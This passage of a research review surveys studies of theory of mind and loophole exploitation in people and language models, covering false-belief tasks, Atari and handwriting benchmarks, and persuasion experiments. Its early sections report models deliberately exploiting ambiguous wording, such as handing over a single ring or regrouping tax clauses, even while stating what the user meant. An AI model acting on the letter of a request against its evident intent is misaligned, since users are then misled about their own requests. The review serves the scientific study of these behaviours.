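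Murthy and colleagues looked for that understanding in language models by giving them the kind of questions they had given people. They asked the models how much trouble a loophole would cause, how upset the other person would be and how funny it was, and had them invent loopholes too. These questions test whether a model's judgments resemble human ones, but not what it would do with a loophole when pursuing a goal.

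In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated systems of rules, 32 of them based on real regulations that were later amended to close known loopholes. They removed those amendments and trained a model to write strategies that scored well under the remaining rules. They did not tell it to look for loopholes. Whenever it found one, they added a rule against it and continued training.

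For the real regulations, the model's strategies covered 61% of the loopholes that the authorities had later closed. Without this training, the same model covered 54% with the same number of attempts, so the training added less than eight percentage points. The model may also have encountered some of these famous loopholes in its original training text. Ullman and his co-authors' objection applies here because the experiment rewarded a high score, which a model could earn without representing what the lawmakers wanted.

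Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin told each model to keep as many objects as possible, such as gold rings, but also to comply with the user, who then asked for "some". A model that handed over a single ring followed the wording of the request but probably not what the user meant. In a separate question, the researchers asked whether the user wanted one ring or more than one.

Eleven of the 14 models always answered that the user wanted more than one object, and the other three were small models. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B still gave away just one object in 318 of 480 trials. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash also exploited the loophole, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually gave more than one.

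Another test used tax rules with an ambiguous "and" and "or". Suppose a client pays 30% if she "lives in Texas and is married or has donated to charity", and 10% otherwise. She lives in New York, is single and has donated:

- (Texas and married) or donated: true, so she pays 30%.
- Texas and (married or donated): false, so she pays 10%.

The researchers also swapped the two rates, so a model could favour the client in both versions only by changing how it grouped the words. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B did this more than the other models, although Claude had mostly not used the loophole in the ring test. Stronger models were therefore not consistently more likely to exploit every kind of ambiguity.

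These results are evidence against the general claim that language models cannot infer the spirit of a request. Some models could state what the user meant but still acted on another reading, and they mentioned both the ambiguity and the conflict of goals in their written reasoning. This behaviour meets most of the conditions for exploiting a loophole as people do.

One doubt remains because the researchers supplied the goal in the model's instructions, so giving away one ring may have been an attempt to satisfy two sets of orders at once. The models that exploited the loophole also did so regardless of the objects' price or how many of them the models had. Choi and colleagues would expect a person to be more generous with paper clips than with gold rings, because keeping a paper clip is hardly worth the risk of being caught.

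These models date from 2024 and 2025. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) provides newer evidence from a setting without a selfish goal. Language models judged Korean customer-support conversations against written rules, and in 36 cases a client only hinted that an exception applied. Depending on the model, 43% to 92% of verdicts followed the literal reading. Claude Sonnet 5.5 followed it in 78% of verdicts when the rules were in Korean and 65% when they were in English.

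A literal verdict here is not a loophole, because the judge gains nothing by it. But the effect of language suggests that details that should be irrelevant can affect whether a model acts on the intended meaning. A model may infer the spirit of a request when asked about it but fail to use that inference in another task.

### Automatic behaviour

Inverse planning assumes that people plan their actions, but often they don't. For example, a customer might reply "You too" when a waiter says "Enjoy your meal". An observer who took the reply as considered would conclude that the customer thinks the waiter is about to eat. Hardly anyone concludes this, because the reply is so clearly automatic. Ullman and Ilona Bass wrote about how people detect automatic behaviour in a 2024 article for *American Psychologist*.

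Under the planning model, a planner's actions should change when the effort they require changes, while a habit may continue. People could use this difference as a clue that someone is acting automatically. Suppose a man has always walked around a table in his office, and one morning the table is gone. If he still takes the detour, he is walking farther than he needs to.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there was a 20% chance he was walking on autopilot, and that a person on autopilot would still take the detour 90% of the time, compared with 10% for a person paying attention. The probability that he was on autopilot and took the detour is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the probability that he was paying attention and took it is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Seeing the detour therefore raises the probability of autopilot to 0.18 / 0.26, or about 69%. The day before, with the table in place, the same detour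 would not have been evidence of autopilot, since an attentive person would have taken it too.

If people rely on this clue, they should find automatic behaviour hard to spot in an unchanging routine and easier to spot once something unexpected happens. A pupil might not notice that a teacher is reciting a script until someone asks an unusual question and the teacher carries on with the next line.

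The distinction also matters for judging people who stick to the letter of a rule. A clerk who rejects a form because the date is in the wrong format is exploiting a loophole if they are using the rule to get rid of the customer, but not if they are stamping forms without thinking.

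## Comparing machines with people

A program can give the same answers as a person without reaching them in the same way. Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) made this point about deep learning in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*. Deep learning trains many-layered networks of simple units on large amounts of data, and at the time such networks were starting to match people at recognising objects and playing video games. The article appeared in a journal in 2017, alongside 27 commentaries.

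### The case for intuitive theories in machines

Lake and colleagues argued that these networks, like the classifier that labels flying mugs "anger", mostly recognised patterns. People also build models of what causes what, and can use them to pursue a new goal.

Intuitive physics and intuitive psychology help people learn new tasks quickly. Someone trying a new video game already expects objects to be solid and to keep existing. After watching an expert steer around birds in the game, a newcomer can infer that the birds are dangerous without hitting one. "Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" calls this early knowledge "start-up software" and argues that machines need it to learn as people do. The article takes no position on whether the knowledge is innate, and it allows that a machine might learn it rather than have engineers build it in.

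Lake and colleagues proposed two test problems. In the Characters Challenge, a learner sees one example of an unfamiliar handwritten letter, then has to recognise the letter in other people's handwriting, draw a new example, divide the letter into strokes and invent letters in the same style. People had an error rate of about 4% on the recognition part. The best neural networks had an error rate of 23% after training on five alphabets. A program by Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, which represents each letter as a series of pen strokes, matched people after the same training as the networks.

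The other problem was Frostbite, a 1983 Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by hopping across drifting ice floes. A network called DQN played for 924 hours and scored less than 10% of what a professional gamer scored after two hours of practice. Improved versions reached 96% of the professional's score, but one of them played barely better than random after its first two hours. Ullman watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and, after about 15 minutes of practice, scored 7,810 in one game, compared with the professional's average of 4,335. Ullman's score is only an anecdote, but luck can't explain such a large gap in practice time.

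The article also listed new goals for the same game, such as getting the lowest possible score or beating a friend by only a little. A person can switch to these goals immediately, but DQN would need retraining.

### The main objection, and the gaps that have closed

Deep-learning researchers objected that the comparison was unfair because a human player brings years of experience, while the network starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed, and said this was why machines needed a comparable starting point.

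The harder question was where that starting point should come from. In *Building on prior knowledge without building it in*, a commentary on the article, Hansen, Lampinen and colleagues argued that neural networks could learn to use prior knowledge efficiently. They also saw many drawbacks in committing to compositional representations, which build complex ideas out of reusable parts. In their reply, *Ingredients of intelligence* (2017), Lake, Ullman and colleagues named nature versus nurture as one of the main disagreements and looked for ways to move beyond it. In the original article, they had doubted that it was realistic to hope that more data, richer tasks and more computing power would be enough.

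That doubt now looks mostly wrong for language. In 2016 Lake and colleagues wrote that machines lagged "strikingly" behind people in using language. Language models have since closed most of that gap, mainly by learning to predict huge amounts of text, without a hand-built physics engine or theory of mind. This supports the commentary's view of how to build a capable machine. It is weaker evidence about how children learn, because a child hears far less language than these models are trained on.

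In *The Omniglot challenge*, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019) reported notable progress on recognising a letter from one example, but less on the other four tasks they had set. They also complained that researchers had made the recognition task easier. Most tests, for example, mixed letters from different alphabets, which are easier to tell apart, according to *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021). The network in that paper beat the human score on the harder version, in which all the letters come from one alphabet.

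In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human score on Frostbite and the other 56 games in a common Atari test set, but it trained on billions of frames, compared with 200 million (924 hours of play) for DQN. Today's AI agents can also accept a new goal stated in words, so the inflexibility the article described is no longer typical.

### Two false-belief tasks and eight changes

Language models also let researchers give machines the written tests that psychologists use with children. In early 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, passed false-belief tasks at about the level of a nine-year-old. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) slightly altered Kosinski's stories in ways that should have changed the answers.

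In one of Kosinski's tasks, called "unexpected contents", Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside. The model has to complete one sentence about what Sam believes is in the bag, and another that explains her delight at finding it by naming what she loves eating. The right answer to both is "chocolate", and GPT-3.5 gave it probabilities of 99% and 82%.

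In the other task, "unexpected transfer", John puts a cat in a basket and leaves. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves too. When John comes back, he should think the cat is in the basket and look for it there. GPT-3.5 gave "basket" a probability of 98% both for where John thinks the cat is and for where he will look.

Ullman made four changes to each story. The table shows the probability of the answer that was right in the original story but wrong after the change.

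| Change to the story | What the person believes | What the person loves eating, or where they will look |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% | 78% |
| A friend told Sam about the popcorn, and she believes the friend | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% | 63% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% | 90% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them, and John looks around | 97% | 74% |
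| Mark phoned John to say he would move the cat, and John believed him | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% | 54% |

The last change is the most revealing because it adds very little to the story. Mark put the cat in the box, so he should look there. A model that had only learned the pattern "people in these stories look in the wrong place" would predict that he looks in the basket, as GPT-3.5 did.

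GPT-3.5 did give the correct answer in one case, putting 58% on Sam loving popcorn when the bag was transparent. Ullman had reported a failure here in an earlier version of the paper, but later traced it to an accidental double space before "Sam finds the bag". With the extra space, "chocolate" was the more likely answer, at 53%. An extra space should not change the answer, so the correction supports his view that the model was fragile. But it also shows that a result from a single wording proves little, whether the model passes or fails.

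The paper also reports only one main story for each change, tests only one model and has no human comparison group. Some of the stories could be clearer. In the last one, John and Mark return together and "don't know what happened" while they were away, which might make a reader suspect that somebody else had moved the cat again.

### What a failure proves

Ullman argued against averaging GPT-3.5's failures on eight odd cases with its many successes. He compared it to a machine that gets 100 problems such as 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 right but completely fails at 213 × 261. It would be wrong to conclude that this machine is 99% of the way to multiplication, because the failure suggests that it memorised answers and never learned a general method.

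The analogy works if the failure comes from not knowing the method. But a pupil who knows long multiplication can still get 213 × 261 wrong by forgetting to carry a digit. So researchers need to know what caused a failure before they give it more weight than a hundred successes.

Kosinski had argued that if language models pass these tests, either they have theory of mind or the tests do not measure it. Ullman replied that GPT-3.5 did not really pass, and that Kosinski's argument would fail even for a model that did. When people judge another mind, they also consider what probably produced the behaviour. A recorded voice that says "have a nice day" is not being friendly, though a neighbour saying it would be. Researchers have good reason to think that children solve the tests by reasoning about beliefs, so the tests can be valid for children and still prove little about a machine trained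 on vast amounts of text.

He also argued that researchers should start from a strong presumption against theory of mind in machines, because people readily see minds where there are none, such as in the wind. The danger is that no test result could then change a sceptic's view. Ullman thought machines could have theory of mind, and suggested combining language models with explicit models of how people reason about minds. But his argument leaves open what evidence should count as success.

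### The replies

Kosinski published a revised study in 2024 that tested 11 language models on 40 new tasks. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the tasks, so that models could not have memorised them. To get credit for a task, a model had to solve eight versions of it, including some in which the character's belief was true. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. This result is stronger than the one Ullman had criticised, because a model that always chose the false belief would have received no credit.

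Also in 2024, James Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched or beat people on several tests, including tests of false beliefs and indirect requests. They gave people altered stories like Ullman's, and people did worse on these than on the originals, but still much better than the models. The changes were therefore not "trivial" for people, although the added difficulty does not explain the whole gap between people and models.

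Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, looked for the cause of the failures. They used 14 stories about transparent containers with the wrong label and ran each one 20 times. In each story, the model had to choose between the label and the real contents. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were each right only about 20% of the time. The researchers then added one hint at a time:

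- Replacing "transparent" with "see-through" did not help.
- When the story said that the character read the label and then looked at the container, GPT-4 rose to 40%.
- When it said that the character also recognised what was inside, GPT-4 reached 90% and GPT-3.5 reached 54%.

The researchers tested whether a longer story helped simply by putting more words between the label and the question. GPT-4 got 56% right when the character "visualizes" the contents, but only 27% when the character instead recognises what the label says.

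Pi and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 did more than match surface patterns but often failed to infer that someone who can see through a container knows what it holds. This explains well where the answers went wrong, but it only partly defends the model, because knowing that people learn things by seeing them is arguably part of theory of mind, and the most helpful hint comes close to giving away the answer.

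### Matching answers and matching computation

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) argued in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that researchers who disagree about whether language models have theory of mind are often answering different questions. One question is whether a model that reads about an action infers the same mental state as a person who sees it. The other is whether the model reaches that answer by the same computation as the person. Most of the evidence for theory of mind in language models addresses the first question, while most of the evidence against it was meant to address the second.

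They illustrated the difference with the mirror test, in which an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead sees its reflection. Reaching for its own forehead suggests that it recognises itself. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detected a red dot. The robot would pass, but this would not show that it recognised itself or that the test was useless for children.

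Hu and colleagues prefer to ask whether a model reaches its answers the way people do. This is hard to answer, partly because psychologists do not agree on how people infer what others believe and want. People might use inverse planning, imagine themselves in the other person's place, or rely on learned cues. Hu and colleagues suggest testing whether a model can transfer a principle from one situation to another, and looking inside the network for quantities that represent beliefs and goals. They also recommend using open models that stay unchanged, because a company can train a commercial model on published failures so that it passes the old test items without any change in its general method.

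Hu and colleagues also concede that altered stories like those in the 2023 paper may test general reasoning as well as theory of mind. A model could fail the transparent-bag story because it did not connect "transparent" with the scene. Readers of written stories also assume that a writer mentions things for a reason. If a story keeps bringing up a label, a reader may suspect that it matters, whereas a child watching puppets could ignore it. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend control questions for these extra demands and a human comparison group, neither of which the 2023 paper had.

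### Newer models

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, do much better than GPT-3.5 on most of the changes. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories for seven of the eight changes, leaving out the question about the person who moved the object. They tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini. All four models got most of the answers right on the four bag-type changes and on the phone call. Claude scored 10 out of 14 points overall with reasoning on, including full marks on those five changes, and 7 with reasoning off.

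The models still did poorly on the other two changes. Only GPT-5 earned any credit for the transparent containers in the transfer story, and no model earned any when the object was on the containers. Claude called the second story a "classic false belief task" and answered that the character would go to the old location. But the new version left out Ullman's sentence about looking around the room. A reader could reasonably take the question to be about where the character would go first, so this failure is weak evidence. De Haan and colleagues attribute the overall improvement to models finding the right solution more reliably, and doubt that the models have gained a new form of theory of mind.

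Models look less capable when a test requires them to use what they learn about someone. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had people and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, try to persuade a simple bot to choose a particular policy out of three. The bot initially preferred a second policy. Two particular facts would change its choice to the target policy, but telling it everything would make it choose the third. The persuader therefore had to find out what the bot knew and wanted, then reveal only the right facts.

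When the persuaders could see the bot's knowledge and preferences, o3 succeeded 65% of the time and people succeeded 22% of the time. When they had to ask about them, o3's success rate fell to 6%, no better than chance, while people's was 29%. In those games, o3 asked fewer questions than people did and revealed about twice as many facts.

The result reversed when human volunteers played the bot's part. Even with the volunteers' knowledge and preferences hidden, o3 persuaded them 51% of the time, compared with 34% for human persuaders. Real people may offer information or respond to rhetoric, which the bot never did, so success at persuasion is poor evidence of theory of mind. Failure with the bot is not conclusive evidence against it either, since Moore and colleagues acknowledge that o3 may have struggled with planning or with such an unhelpful partner. Developers have since released stronger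 models than those tested in the two studies.

### Other studies of models from Ullman's lab

In 2024 Ullman applied the method of his altered stories to pictures. He showed AI models images that resembled famous optical illusions but contained no illusion, such as two circles that look different in size and really are. Many of the models still described the images as illusions.

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) studied whether a language model can stand in for a varied group of people, as some psychologists have proposed. They had models simulate many individuals and compared the range of concepts among those simulated individuals with data from real people. No model was as diverse as the human group. Models with alignment training, which adjusts a model towards answers that people or other AI systems rate highly, were generally less diverse than similar models without it.

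In a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, Murthy, Ullman and others studied how language models trade one value against another. They used an existing model of polite speech, in which a speaker balances being informative against sparing the listener's feelings. They fitted it to the language models' choices to estimate how much weight each goal carried. Reasoning models tended to favour being informative, and instructions to prioritise a different goal shifted the balance in predictable ways. The weights describe the choices well enough to compare language models, but a good fit does not prove that the language models compute those weights.
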